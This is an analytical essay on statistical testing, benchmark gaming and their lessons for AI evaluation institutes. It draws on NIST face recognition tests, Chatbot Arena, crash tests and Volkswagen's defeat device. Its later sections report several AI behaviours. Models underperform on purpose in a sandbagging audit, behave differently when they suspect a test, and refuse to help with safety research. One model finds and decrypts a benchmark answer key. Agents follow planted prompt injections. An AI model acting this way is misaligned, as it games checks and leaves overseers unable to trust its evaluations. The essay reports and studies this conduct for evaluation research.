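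The rule of three applies to tests that find no errors. If a system passes $n$ independent trials without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident only that its true failure rate is below about $3/n$. If it passes 300 trials, the limit is 1%, because a system that fails 1% of the time still has about a 5% chance of passing all 300.

Under both rules, testing for rare failures in AI models takes many runs. Suppose an AI agent deletes files it was told to leave alone in one task out of 10,000. If customers gave it a million tasks a day, this would happen 100 times a day. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, a tester needs 30,000 runs without a failure. Measuring the rate with the accuracy of the rule of 30 takes about 300,000 runs. At ten minutes and two dollars a run, the 30,000 runs would cost $60,000 and take 208 days one after another, or less time at the same cost if run in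 parallel.

The trials must also be independent, which is easy to get wrong with AI models. Ten runs on each of 30 scenarios make 300 runs, but they provide little evidence about situations outside those 30. If the model fails in one in 20 kinds of situation, there is about a 21% chance that the 30 scenarios include none of those kinds, and running each scenario ten times doesn't reduce that chance. An evaluation institute that reports 300 runs without a failure should therefore also report how many different scenarios they covered.

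Testers can find rare failures faster by searching for them, for instance by rewriting a prompt until the model fails. This is a sensible way to find things to fix, but it doesn't measure the error rate, because nobody knows how often customers would enter the same prompt.

### The 2019 demographic study

An overall FMR is an average over many kinds of people. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (NIST IR 8280, December 2019), NIST studied how error rates differ between groups. It ran nearly 200 algorithms from nearly 100 developers on over 18 million pictures of over 8 million people, drawn from four collections.

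NIST found that false positive rates often varied across groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates often varied by factors below three. In the good-quality photographs from immigration applications, false positive rates were highest among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest among Eastern Europeans. Women, the old and the very young also had higher rates. A number of algorithms developed in China instead had low false positive rates for East Asians, which suggests that the faces in the training data explain part of the gap.

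Bad photographs and false positives are largely separate problems. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that false negatives depend strongly on image quality. A camera that underexposes dark skin, or that nobody adjusts for very tall people, will make a system miss matches more often for some groups. Better lighting won't remove the differences in false positives between groups. These occur even when the photographs are excellent, because the algorithm gives pairs of strangers higher scores in some groups than in others.

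The gaps are still easy to find. One of Grother's charts shows an algorithm from the Slovak company Innovatrics running with the same threshold worldwide. It falsely matches about one in 24,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35, and about one in 1,550 pairs of Ghanaian men of the same age.

In a search, the makeup of the database also matters. In another of Grother's examples, a database holds 20,000 people from a group with an FMR of one in 100,000 and 80,000 from a group with an FMR of one in 10 million, and nobody falsely matches anyone in the other group. If the owner runs 1,000 searches for people from each group who aren't in the database, the searches produce 200 false matches for the smaller group and 8 for the larger. A vendor could truthfully say that the system raises false alarms in about 10% of searches, but the rate is 20% for one group and 0.8% for the other.

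NIST's 2019 search test, which used an FBI collection of 1.6 million American mugshots, found higher false positive rates for African American women (Price, 2019, *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition Software*, relaying NIST's announcement). Not every algorithm had the gap, and the most equitable algorithms were also among the most accurate, so a buyer who looks up the results may not have to trade accuracy for fairness.

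The industry preferred to talk about absolute rates. The Security Industry Association (2020) noted that only 4 of 116 algorithms tested on mugshots had a false match rate above 1% for any group. That argument is fair for unlocking a phone or a door, where a hundredfold difference between two tiny rates may never matter. But 1% is a very loose limit for a search, because each search of a database of 1.6 million would produce 16,000 false matches.

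NIST now publishes several measures of the gap between groups for each 1:1 algorithm, including the ratio of the worst group's FMR to the best group's. Each measure can mislead. Suppose algorithm A has an FMR of one in 10 million for its best group and one in 100,000 for its worst, while algorithm B has one in 100,000 and one in 10,000. A's ratio is 100 and B's is 10, so B looks fairer, although A has a lower FMR for every group. *Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, 2026) reports that research by the testing company Fime and academic partners also found that no single fairness metric is reliable.

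NIST's reporting has made the gaps between demographic groups visible but has not closed them. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that the leaders on several of the test's photo sets changed in the September 2026 update of the 1:1 results, almost seven years after the study, but the gaps persisted.

### Saturation and the order of the table

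A test saturates when the best systems make so few errors that it can hardly separate them. Brendan Klare of Rank One Computing (now ROC) described this in an April 2025 talk at NIST, *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition* (Klare, 2025). He compared the ten best algorithms from the previous three years with the ten best older ones on each of NIST's photo sets. The error rate had barely changed on frontal mugshots, but it had fallen by a factor of about 1.3 on border kiosk pictures, 1.5 on comparisons of visa photos with border photos, and more than three on faces turned at least 45 degrees to the side.

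Anyone who looked only at the mugshot results would have concluded that the field had stalled, when accuracy on side views was improving rapidly. Improvement also varies by test within individual companies. In July 2025, Paravision reported that its new version had cut errors by 6.9% on border kiosk comparisons and by 66.6% on searches with full side views, according to Biometric Update.

Klare asked whether the remaining mugshot errors could be identical twins, terrible photographs, or mistakes in NIST's own records. If all the best algorithms give the "wrong" answer on the same pair, the label may be wrong. He suggested that NIST study the leftover errors one by one and share its findings with vendors. Grother lists very poor images, long gaps between photographs, children and injuries among the remaining causes. Ten years after enrollment, for instance, a 2024 algorithm from Clearview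 AI missed 15.5% of girls and 22.3% of boys who had been young teenagers in their first photograph.

Klare also proposed making the test harder by measuring misses at a lower FMR, one in 10 million or one in 100 million. By the rule of 30, an FMR of one in 100 million needs 3 billion comparisons, which one processor core can do in three and a half days. Labeling errors are a bigger obstacle than computing time. NIST would expect only 30 false matches in 3 billion comparisons, so a dozen people who appear in the records under two names would spoil the measurement.

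Klare also complained that most people take the default order of the table on NIST's 1:1 web page for the ranking. The table lists results on seven photo sets but is sorted by default on only one, the comparison of visa photos with border photos. One of only two vendors in the top ten on all seven sets appeared fifth, although it had the second-lowest average error rate. Klare works for a vendor, so he has an interest in how the table is sorted, but anyone can check his point. In March 2026 his company's new algorithm came fourth on mugshots, fifth on border photos and 14th on one of the side-view sets, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

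The results of August and September 2026 are consistent with a test that is nearly saturated in places. Singal (2026) reported in *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* that the gaps between vendors were narrowing, and that vendors were competing on scalability and side views. IDEMIA Public Security announced that it led all mugshot searches and had cut its errors on searches with border photos by more than 40% since 2025. So there was still room for improvement outside mugshots.

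*New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy's multidimensionality* (Singal, 2026) reports that in September TrueSight Laboratories, a little-known American developer, rose quickly up the search table after a strong first appearance in the 1:1 test. A company on its first entry has had no feedback from NIST to tune to, so the result is probably real. It also supports Klare's view that dozens of companies now sell excellent algorithms, and that agencies can choose among them on cost, support and hardware. Buyers in that position can still use a saturated test to identify vendors that are good enough, even if they can't use it to find the best one.

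### What the laboratory leaves out

Vendors whose products don't fit NIST's test have argued that it measures the wrong thing. Biometric Update's *Face biometrics vendors Oosto and FaceTec identify limitations to NIST FRVTs* summarizes the objections that Oosto, a maker of video surveillance software, listed in 2022. Oosto objected that even NIST's "wild" photographs are fairly clear, with good light and a camera at about face height. A shop's ceiling camera looks down on moving people in a crowd, and the test included neither crowds nor extreme angles. FaceTec, whose 3D face checks for phones can't enter NIST's test, made similar objections.

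Both companies have products to sell, but the objection about video is sound. Grother shows that very small images of different people can produce high scores, and that false matches increase as the head turns away from the camera. A threshold that gives an FMR of one in a million on passport photographs may give a much higher FMR on blurry stills from a ceiling camera. Grother cites the American drugstore chain Rite Aid. The Federal Trade Commission said the chain's face recognition system produced thousands of false matches, and banned the company from using the technology for five years.

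FaceTec's case is weaker. It claimed a false acceptance rate of one in 125 million. By the rule of three, supporting that figure would take 375 million independent comparisons, even if none produced a false match. Buyers can't be expected to accept such a number without evidence. But phone checks do need a public test, because banks and tax agencies rely on them and, according to Klare, nobody knows which vendor is best at comparing a selfie with a driver's license.

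Scenario tests, which put cameras and people in a mock setting, can answer part of the objection. In its 2020 rally, the Department of Homeland Security tested 60 combinations of cameras and matching algorithms on 582 volunteers. The median combination identified about 93% of people without masks and 77% of those with them, and the best reached 100% and 96%. Because the rally tested the cameras as well as the algorithms, it could measure how much of the difference came from cameras that failed to take a usable picture, which a test on stored photographs could not.

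A test with 582 volunteers has only about 169,000 different pairs. By the rule of 30, that is enough to measure a false match rate (FMR) of about one in 5,600, but far too few to measure one in a million. A border agency needs to know both how often a system fails to recognize the right person, which scenario tests measure well, and how often it accepts the wrong one, which NIST's files measure much better.

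### Whether AI abilities have a right answer

The main objection to using face recognition as a model for testing AI is that face recognition has clear right answers. Two photographs either show the same person or they don't, and a passport office usually knows which. A false match is the same kind of event in every test, so NIST can count false matches, and anyone who doubts the count can in principle repeat it.

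Dangerous capability is harder to measure than accuracy in face recognition. Whether a model's advice would help somebody make a biological weapon depends on who is asking, what they already know and what equipment they have. Experts can disagree about the same answer. Good conduct is vaguer still, because it covers honesty, obedience, restraint and judgment, which sometimes conflict. There is also no common unit, so a score of 40% on one set of hacking problems can't be compared with 40% on another. Critics add that the government had an advantage in testing face recognition because it owned millions of labeled portraits, and that it has no such advantage with text.

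The objection partly overstates how solid the older test is. NIST's records included wrong names and pictures of T-shirts, and an FMR of one in a million is a chosen convention. Governments also have private knowledge about weapons and hacking that no company can match, as the NSA's role in the classified benchmark shows. The objection is still serious, but its strength depends on the subject of the test.

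In a typical hacking test, the model has to break into a computer and find a short piece of hidden text, called a flag. It either finds the flag or doesn't. The American and British institutes already used this kind of test in their joint report on OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. o1 solved 18 of 40 public hacking challenges (45%), and the best earlier model solved 14 (35%). The standard error on each score is nearly eight percentage points, so the gap alone is weak evidence that o1 was better at hacking.

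The British institute has since built longer tests, including a simulated company network that an attacker must complete 32 steps to take over. In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 attempts out of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later finished in 2 out of 10. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 7% to 65%, so ten attempts each are too few to rank the two models. The results do show that both models can take over the network, which is more important because an attacker can try as often as they like.

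The institute also published margins of error for its separate hacking tasks. On the hardest level, GPT-5.5 scored about 71% and Mythos Preview about 69%, each with a margin of eight or nine points. NIST follows the same good practice in its iris test, reporting error rates with 90% confidence ranges. The hacking tests lack realism, though, because the simulated network had no defenders watching it and no penalty for setting off alarms. Success there doesn't show that a model could break into a well-guarded company.

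Biology is harder because nobody may directly test the outcome that matters. Institutes use substitutes, such as written questions, plans that experts grade, and trials in which people with little training attempt harmless laboratory work. The choice of substitute can change the conclusion. The British institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that novices with AI models were almost five times as likely to write workable plans for recovering a virus as novices with only the internet.

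*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial by the research group Active Site, put 153 novices in a real laboratory for eight weeks and gave about half of them AI models. About 5% of those with AI completed the whole set of core tasks, compared with about 7% of those with only the internet. Those percentages represent four or five people in each group, too few to show much either way. In a statistical model of the separate steps, the estimated benefit of AI was a factor of about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.6, where a value below 1 would mean harm.

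Laboratory work has right answers, since the cells either grow or don't, but getting those answers is slow and expensive. The trial tested models from mid-2025, and by the time such a trial ends, developers have released better ones. A written plan is quick to grade, but it doesn't test the manual skills that most beginners fail at.

METR measures autonomy, meaning how much a model can do without human help, by estimating the length of software task that the model completes half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it. In February 2026 METR put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, with a range from 6 to 98 hours, and warned that its tasks were nearly saturated, meaning that too few were hard enough for the model to fail. Klare had the same problem with the mugshots, but in METR's case it also made the estimate very uncertain. The British institute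 tests narrower skills that a model would need to copy itself to other computers. According to its Trends Report, success on them rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but doing most of the steps separately is still much easier than doing all of them in a row.

### How much effort to put in

Unlike a face algorithm, which runs with fixed settings and does the same amount of processing on every pair of images, an AI model's score depends on how many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) the tester lets it use. The British institute measured this on its simulated networks in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026). When it raised the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the models got up to 59% further. Using the extra tokens required no skill, and progress hadn't leveled off at the highest limit, so every score is a lower limit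 on what the model can do.

The institute could handle budgets the way NIST handles thresholds. A hacking score means little without a fixed budget, just as an FNMR means little without a fixed FMR. The institute did fix the budget at 10 million tokens to compare models over time. The average number of steps completed on the 32-step network rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It could also plot success against spending, as NIST plots FNMR against FMR. An official could then see what a criminal with $100 or a state with $100,000 could do, and decide which to worry about.

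Safeguards can also be measured by the expert time needed to defeat them. The Trends Report compares how long the institute's experts needed to find a technique that gets past a model's refusals across biological weapons requests. It took them 10 minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later. The experts succeeded on every system they tested, so a pass rate would not have distinguished the two models. The times also depend on the team's skill, and a better team might need less time.

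Safeguards, like face recognition systems, have two error rates. A filter that blocks every request would stop every attack but be useless, so a developer that reports how many attacks its filter stops should also report how many harmless requests it blocks.

The objection is strongest for conduct. Some conduct is easy to count. In its September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, CAISI planted malicious instructions in the material that AI agents were working on, and agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model followed them 12 times as often as agents running on the American models. Other conduct has to be judged. In 2026 the British institute reported on whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. It confirmed no cases of sabotage, and by the rule of three the strength of that result depends on how many separate situations it tried. But two of the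 models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, often refused to help with the research, citing concerns about its direction or scope.

A tester cannot look up whether a refusal like that is a failure, a reasonable scruple or quiet sabotage. An institute can still have several people judge the same transcripts separately and publish how often they agree. If two judges disagree about one transcript in ten, a two-point difference between models is very weak evidence that the models really differ.

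## How vendors game tests, and how programs respond

A vendor games a test when it raises its score by more than it improves its product. Some gaming breaks a rule, some uses a gap in the rules, and some is close to what the tester asked for. Vendors have done it in four main ways: entering several versions and showing only the best, entering under several names, building a product for the exact test, and making a product detect the test and behave differently during it.

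### Showing only the best version

The best documented case of selective reporting comes from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a privately run AI leaderboard. Visitors to its website type a request, see answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one. A statistical method turns the votes into a score for each model, adjusting for the strength of its opponents. A model that leads its rival by 100 points wins about 64% of the votes between them, and a 10-point lead corresponds to about 51%.

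Singh, Nan and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (April 2025) that a few companies had been testing many unreleased versions of their models on Chatbot Arena and publishing only the score of the one they chose. They analyzed records of 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 providers. To identify the owners of unnamed models, they also scraped about 5,800 head-to-head comparisons between January and March 2025 and collected the models' answers about their own identity. They counted 27 private models from Meta in March alone, just before Meta released Llama 4, and ten from Google. They found none from academic laboratories.

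They then tried the method themselves. In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of a small model without telling the site's operators. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other companies' models in between. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. A company that could submit both and keep the better score would have gained several places in each case, even though the first two models were identical.

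Arena replied that the identical copies' scores have overlapping margins of error, so the gap between them is statistical noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that picks the best of several scores benefits from that noise.

Arena had a better case on the size of the effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives two inconsistent figures from its simulation, a gain of about 100 points from ten variants and a gain of about 50 points from 20. Arena objected that such figures depend on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose. Arena itself estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking toward zero as new votes arrive.

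The margins on the identical copies allow a rough check. They were about 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 10. The best of 27 equally good entries would then score about two standard errors, or 20 points, too high, which is much closer to Arena's figure of 11 than to 100. Even 11 points would be worth three or four places. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top model beat the 20th in 58% of votes in March 2026, which is a gap of about 56 points, or three points per place.

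The two sides also disagreed about fairness. Arena said it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, that any provider could test as many variants as the site had room for, and that it had tested nine for Cohere. Several critics disclosed that they work at Cohere, which enters its own models. Neither side disputed that a provider could test a model privately and never publish the score.

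Meta also entered a special version of Llama 4, tuned to please human voters. When Meta released Llama 4, this version, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", ranked second on the leaderboard behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Arena published more than 2,000 of its battles, which showed that it wrote longer answers with more formatting and emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The version that anyone could download then finished far lower, in 32nd place according to a social media post quoted in TechEdt's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

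A fall from 2nd to 32nd is far too large to be luck, so the tuning mattered much more than picking the top scorer among equally good variants. Submitting a customized version probably didn't break the rules. heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, despite its title, notes that nothing specifically forbade customized versions and that the name did include "Experimental". But the site's operators said that Meta's reading of their policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

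Arena has since tightened its rules. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a company that offers a model on the site before its full release must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If the released model differs, Arena takes the tested one off the leaderboard until it can test the released one. Any score that includes votes from before the release counts as preliminary until enough new votes come in. Once Arena starts testing a public model, the provider can't stop the test.

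These rules work well against special versions but only partly against selective reporting. Providers may test several private variants and withdraw any of them, and Arena shares those results only with the provider. Requiring new votes after release removes most of the luck from the winner's score, but the public still can't see how many versions lost.

NIST has a simpler rule. It publishes every completed result under the company's name, so a face recognition company can privately compare versions only on its own photographs. But NIST's main results cover only each developer's two newest algorithms. In March 2020, NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) dropped older results from three developers under this policy. A company could therefore push an embarrassing score off the main list by submitting twice more, though the score would stay in the archive.

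When the tester has no such rule, a score can still be judged by how much hidden testing it would take to explain it. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) calculates how many variants a company could have secretly tried before its published lead stopped being convincing. That number is higher when the variants make nearly the same mistakes, because each extra one then adds little chance of a lucky score. One lead in the paper's examples would still be convincing if the company had tried up to 17 fairly similar variants, but not if it had tried 27.

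They applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of open-weight models. Of 394 gaps between neighboring models, 391 were too small to be evidence of a difference, even if every company had entered just one version. The third-placed model's lead over the fourth was one of the exceptions, but three hidden variants would have been enough to explain it. Selective reporting is therefore a secondary problem for most places on that board, because chance alone could explain the order of most neighboring models.

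Hays and colleagues prove that Arena's ranking method rewards a company for entering copies of the same model, since each copy collects its own random set of votes. They propose requiring each company to rank its own entries from best to worst in advance. If the votes contradict that ranking, the affected models all get the lowest score among them. For example, if a company ranks a model above an identical copy and the copy scores higher by luck, both get the original's lower score, so the copy gains the company almost nothing.

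A developer often has several checkpoints shortly before a release. An evaluation institute could have the developer state which one it intends to release before the institute tests any of them, and then publish how many it tested. In tests of dangerous abilities, where the lowest score is the most flattering, the declaration would stop the developer from quoting whichever checkpoint happened to look most harmless.

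### Entering under several names

A limit on submissions works only if the tester knows who is submitting. ImageNet, the image classification benchmark, had a server that scored entries against hidden answers and allowed each team two submissions a week. In June 2015 the organizers announced that a group at Baidu, the Chinese internet company, had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times in less than six months, when the rule would have allowed about 50. Baidu had recently announced an error rate of 4.58%, below Google's 4.82%.

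With a hidden set of 100,000 images, the luckiest of 200 equally good, independent entries would have an error rate about 0.18 percentage points too low, which is most of Baidu's lead of 0.24 points. Baidu's entries were surely not independent, so the gain from luck was probably smaller. Baidu apologized and dismissed the head of the team, and the organizers asked the group not to submit for a year.

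A company would gain more from a second name in NIST's face test than one did from a second account on ImageNet. The second name would double its rate of submission and let it abandon a name with poor scores, which is the one way around the rule that every result is public. NIST checks email domains and websites to guard against this, but a company could set up both in a week. The signed agreement is probably the stronger deterrent, because an executive would have to sign for an organization that doesn't really exist.

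NIST also separates what it has measured from what vendors tell it. It publishes a report card for each entry in its fingerprint test. *Friction Ridge Image and Features (FRIF) Technology Evaluation (TE)* (2025), the card for an algorithm from the French company IDEMIA, states that the company supplied the names on it and that NIST did not verify them. IDEMIA's name is not in doubt, but the same caveat applies to unknown companies. The card also dates IDEMIA's first submission to August 2028, plainly a typing error for 2025. The hashes it lists for every file IDEMIA sent are far more useful for identifying the software than the names or dates.

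TrueSight Laboratories, an American company that Singal called a "mystery" developer, rose up the 1:N rankings in September 2026. Its rise shows the limits of these checks. Nothing suggests that it did anything improper, and letting an unknown company prove itself against large ones is one of the best things about an open test. But a buyer who finds a new name near the top of the table has to ask who owns the company, whether it wrote the algorithm or licensed it, and who will support it in five years, because NIST's results don't include this information.

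The minimum 1:1 accuracy that Singal reported for new entrants to the 1:N test in October 2026 makes it somewhat harder to enter under a false identity, because each new name must first do well in the 1:1 test. NIST could do more by asking every entrant to name its parent company and the original developer of the algorithm. Publishing both would also help in cases where no one is cheating, such as when two products with different names contain the same licensed software and a buyer mistakes them for independent alternatives.

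Frontier AI has few developers, and institutes know them well, so false names are a smaller risk. Relabeled models are more likely. A company can download an open-weight model, train it a little further and submit it as its own, and the institute would then be testing a variant of a model it had already tested. Asking which model a submission is based on would be enough in most cases.

### Building for the exact test

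In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund, added a new crash test. Only the driver's-side quarter of the car's front hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles an hour, as might happen when a car clips a tree or pole. Many cars did badly. Over the next few years carmakers strengthened their cars, and the ratings improved.

In 2016 the institute checked whether the improvements extended to the passenger side. It took seven small SUVs rated "good", its top rating, in the driver-side test and ran the same crash on the passenger side. Only one, the Hyundai Tucson, would have earned the same rating. Three would have been "acceptable", two "marginal", and the Toyota RAV4 "poor". In the RAV4, the barrier pushed the structure about 13 inches further into the passenger's space than it had on the driver's side, and the door came open.

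Researchers could see part of the cause. The two models with the largest differences between sides had extra structure on the driver's side that was missing on the passenger's side. But some cars that looked the same on both sides also did worse on the passenger's side, so an inspection could not have replaced the crash test.

Every car protected its driver as well as its rating indicated, so nobody had cheated. The institute said it had encouraged carmakers to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more models quickly. Protecting the driver also does the most good, because every car on the road has one and many have no front passenger. But more than 1,600 front passengers died in frontal crashes in the United States in 2014, and a family that saw a "good" rating would not have guessed that it applied only to the driver's seat.

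The institute responded by testing the passenger side too. It began to publish passenger-side ratings in 2017 and made them a condition of its highest award. Ten of the first 13 midsize cars it rated were "good", so carmakers could evidently protect both sides once both were tested.

AI developers can build for a test by training on material that resembles it. Singh and colleagues trained versions of one model with different amounts of data from Chatbot Arena and tested them on ArenaHard, a fixed set of Arena-style questions. The win rate was 23.5% with no Arena data and 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the training mix, but performance on other tasks improved little. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and that an AI model, rather than people, judges the answers. The objection weakens the claim about Arena's own ranking, but the experiment still shows that training can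 raise a model's score on one test a lot without improving it much on other tasks.

The experiment also shows that private testing has a second benefit for companies. Each private variant collects prompts from real visitors, which the company may use for training. When Singh and colleagues ran three variants instead of one, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

An evaluation institute can copy the crash testers' approach by holding back a second version of each test that measures the same ability in a different form. For a hacking test, the second version could use a network that takes the same number of steps to break into but runs different software. If a model does much worse on the second version, its score on the first reflected the form of that test more than the ability. An institute should also say which conditions it tested, for example that a model's refusals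 held up in English and that nobody tried other languages.

### Detecting the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected US emissions tests and ran the pollution controls fully only when it found one. In these tests, a car stands on rollers in a laboratory while a driver follows a published pattern of speeds. The software checked whether the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure matched a test. A car on rollers reaches highway speed without anyone turning the wheel, for example, which almost never happens on a road. When the readings didn't match, the software turned the pollution controls down. Emissions of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs and help form smog, then rose to between 10 and 40 times the legal limit, according to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

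Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy without looking for fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, had hired them to measure diesel cars on American roads, partly to show European regulators that diesels could be clean. The researchers put portable measuring equipment in the back of three cars and drove them through California, taking one as far as Seattle. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed near or below the limit.

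The same Volkswagens met the limit on rollers in a laboratory of the California Air Resources Board, the state's pollution regulator. Road driving is harder on any car, so a moderate excess would not have been surprising, but the BMW showed that an excess of 15 times was not inevitable. Comparing road and laboratory results for the same car gave stronger evidence than either measurement alone.

Regulators still needed more than a year to get an explanation. The researchers published their results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions, and in December it recalled about half a million cars for a software update. The California regulator tested updated cars and found their emissions still far over the limit. Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that the cars contained software designed to detect the test, but only after the regulators threatened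 not to certify its 2016 models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

In 1998, seven makers of truck engines settled with the US government over engines that polluted more on the highway than in the test. Regulators then moved toward measuring truck emissions on the road, but they kept running the main tests for cars on rollers, using a published speed pattern.

Within days of announcing the Volkswagen case, the EPA told carmakers that it might test any car under driving conditions it would not specify in advance. The EU went further by adding a road test with portable equipment to its approval process. It had been working on the test before the scandal and made it binding for new models in September 2017. At first, a car could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, a concession to the industry that the EU later reduced. Since 2020, the European Commission has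 also been able to test cars already on sale and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 for each illegal car.

Carmakers must also tell the EPA about any software that weakens the pollution controls in particular conditions. Volkswagen left its test-detecting software out of its applications. The disclosure rule did not prevent the fraud, but it made the case easier to prove, because Volkswagen could not claim it had merely interpreted the rules differently.

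### AI models that recognize tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. It matters most in tests of conduct, where testers might, for example, give a model a chance to deceive its user and watch what it does. If the model behaves well because the situation looks like a test, the result is weak evidence of how it behaves with customers.

To measure whether a model detects that it is being tested, researchers can ask it directly, search the reasoning it writes before answering for remarks about being tested, or examine its internal activity for patterns that correspond to the idea of a test.

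In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to estimate how likely each was to be a test. Given one transcript of each type, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for a human comparison group. This is good evidence that some models could tell tests from real use by early 2025, but it doesn't show that they do so when nobody asks.

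Some AI models write in their reasoning that they suspect they are being tested. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, published in autumn 2025, Anthropic reported that the model said it suspected a test in about 13% of the conversations in an automated audit of its conduct. Some of the scenarios were far-fetched, and it was reasonable for the model to point that out. The 13% figure is a minimum, because a model can treat a situation as a test without writing so.

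Two experiments examined whether the suspicion changes behavior. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal patterns they associated with recognizing a test, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved moderately more often in some scenarios. OpenAI and Apollo Research (2025) studied covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, in OpenAI's reasoning models. They altered the models' written reasoning, and covert actions became rarer when the altered reasoning presented the situation as a test and more common when it presented the situation as real.

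These experiments are better evidence than counts of remarks in which a model suspects a test, because the researchers changed one thing and observed the result. But suppressing a pattern inside a model may disturb other things too, and the scenarios were artificial. Together, the experiments make it likely that awareness of being tested improves some models' results in tests of conduct, but they don't establish the size of the effect in ordinary use.

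By 2026 the problem had started to limit what outside testers could conclude. According to the system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo Research found no serious misconduct in an early version of the model. But the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo didn't think the results provided much evidence either way without substantial further work. Apollo was right not to give a verdict, but an institute committed to scoring every model on a fixed schedule would find that result hard to report.

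The British institute had more success by making its tests more realistic. In its 2026 study of whether models would sabotage safety research, it imitated the software in which a company's own coding assistant would run. An early version of Claude Opus 4.5 suggested it might be in a test less often than Sonnet 4.5 had. But when the institute asked outright, both models could still tell its scenarios from real use. The study's clean result deserves more weight than one from an obviously staged scenario, but less than one from real work.

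Awareness of being tested can also inflate scores on a test of ability. In March 2026 Anthropic reported on a run of BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. On two questions, after long, fruitless searches, Claude Opus 4.6 guessed that the question came from a benchmark, worked out which one, found the encrypted answer key online and decrypted it. The effect on the score was tiny, but the case matters because the model had not been told to look for the key or to avoid it.

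### Company intent and model behavior

Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software that detected the test, but no one has shown that an AI developer has built a model to recognize government tests. The findings on evaluation awareness describe behavior that developers did not intend. Models learn about AI testing from the many papers and articles about it in their training data. If a developer corrects misconduct mainly in staged scenarios, training may also accidentally teach the model to behave well in situations that look staged.

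A tester who sees only inputs and outputs can't tell whether a model lacks an ability or is deliberately hiding it. The British institute and its partners tested this in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). One team prepared five models and trained some of them to do badly on purpose when they recognized a certain kind of test. A second team tried to identify the ones that did, but could not do so reliably from their answers, because those models had learned to imitate a weaker model convincingly. Looking inside the models seemed promising but produced false alarms.

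Further training worked best. When the second team trained the models on a single correct example of the task, the hidden ability came back each time. The method also improved some of the honest models, so a higher score afterwards isn't proof of deceit. But an institute that wants to know how dangerous a model could be needs the higher score, whatever the reason for the lower one. This is a strong argument for agreements that let institutes train a model further, which ordinary customer access often doesn't allow.

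Intent matters more in deciding what to do after the finding. Fines and criminal charges deter companies from writing software like Volkswagen's, but they do little about a habit that a model picked up by accident. A developer who expected punishment for reporting such a habit would also have reason not to look for one. A disclosure rule like the EPA's would suit both cases. A developer would state whether it had trained the model on copies or imitations of the institute's tests, or to act differently when a test seems likely. An honest developer could answer in a paragraph, and if the answer were false, the institute could prove an offense instead of arguing about statistics.

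### Unannounced tests, varied conditions and checks after release

After release, an institute can test a model without warning by opening an ordinary account, as the highway agency does by buying cars from dealers. This prevents a company from serving the government a special version, as Meta did with Chatbot Arena's voters, though the model could still recognize the questions. Accounts that send hundreds of requests about pathogens also tend to get blocked, so the institute would need to arrange with the developer to have such accounts without identifying them. Testing without warning isn't possible before release, because the developer controls all access and knows who is asking.

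Varying the test conditions also works well for AI, and AI testers have an advantage over the emissions researchers because they can run the same model thousands of times and change one detail at a time. The steering wheel had nothing to do with how clean the engine was, so a car whose emissions depended on it was suspicious. An institute can similarly give a model the same task with invented company names and then with realistic ones, or with and without a sentence mentioning an evaluation. If the model misbehaves more often when the signs of a test are removed, the difference is an estimate of how much the original score understated its misbehavior.

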